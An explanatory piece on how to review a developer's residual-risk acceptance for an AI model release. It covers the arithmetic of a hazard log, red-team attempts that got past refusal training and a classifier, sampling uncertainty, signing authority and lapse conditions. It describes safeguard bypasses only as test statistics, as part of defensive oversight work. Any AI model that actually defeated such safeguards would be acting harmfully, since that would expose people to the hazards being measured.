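> The developer accepts an overall residual risk of 0.30 units of harm a year for version 2 of the model, as customers will use it. The board set a limit of 0.50 on 3 March, before testing began. Without safeguards or restrictions, the estimated risk is 20 units a year. Both estimates cover all twenty entries in the hazard log and assume one serious attempt a year in each before restrictions. Access controls remove 80% of the attempts in ten entries. Of 1,000 test attempts, 50 on each entry, 25 got past both refusal training and the classifier. Sampling error alone could put the total as high as 0.44. Testers tried every known bypass on every entry, but a new bypass that works on several entries could raise the total further. At the average failure rate, no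 entry contributes more than 0.025 units, against a limit of 0.05 per entry. If one bypass defeated both safeguards in every entry, harm would occur at a rate of 12 units a year. This acceptance lapses if a bypass like that stays open for more than one day, if attempts exceed the assumed number by more than a tenth, if the model, its safeguards or its access rules change, or if anyone adds an entry. The head of safety, who has the authority to stop the release, made this decision on 20 April after reading the outside testers' report.

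### What a reviewer should check

The reviewer can quickly recompute the total, since ten unrestricted entries at 0.025 and ten restricted ones at 0.005 give 0.30. The reviewer should then compare the list with the hazard log, because a missing or untested entry can matter more than everything else in the statement. If one of the unrestricted entries had not been tested, and so got no credit for refusal training or the classifier, it would contribute 1 instead of 0.025 and bring the total to about 1.3.

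The 25 breaks in 1,000 attempts should come from a test of both safeguards together. An assessor who instead multiplied 5% by 10% would report a total of 0.06, which is five times too low.

The statement applies the average rate to every entry, but the 25 breaks may not be evenly spread. If all 25 were in the ten unrestricted entries, the rate there would be 5% and the total would be 0.50, exactly at the limit. The reviewer should ask for the results by entry.

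Those results will include too few attempts to confirm the limit for each entry. Even an entry with no breaks in fifty attempts could have a true failure rate of up to 5.8%, at 95% confidence, which is above the 5% limit for an unrestricted entry. Showing that a single entry meets the limit takes at least 59 attempts without a break, and several hundred if a few attempts succeed. Until then, the statement supports the total better than it supports any one entry.

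The assumed number of attempts matters as much as the failure rate, since doubling either one doubles the total. The reviewer should ask where "one a year" came from and whether it is consistent with the logs of blocked requests. The sampling range of up to 0.44 doesn't account for uncertainty in the number of attempts, or for the possibility that real attackers are better than the testers.

A reader can easily check when the developer set the limit on overall residual risk and who signed the acceptance. If the limit is dated after the test results, the developer may have chosen it to fit them. If the person who signed can't stop a release, the signature doesn't record a real decision.

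Finally, the reviewer should check that the lapse conditions would take effect in time. A bypass that defeats both safeguards everywhere uses up the remaining 0.20 in about six days if the total is 0.30, or the remaining 0.06 in just under two days if the total is 0.44. One day is therefore a sensible limit, provided someone is on duty to notice the bypass and has permission to restrict the model that same day.
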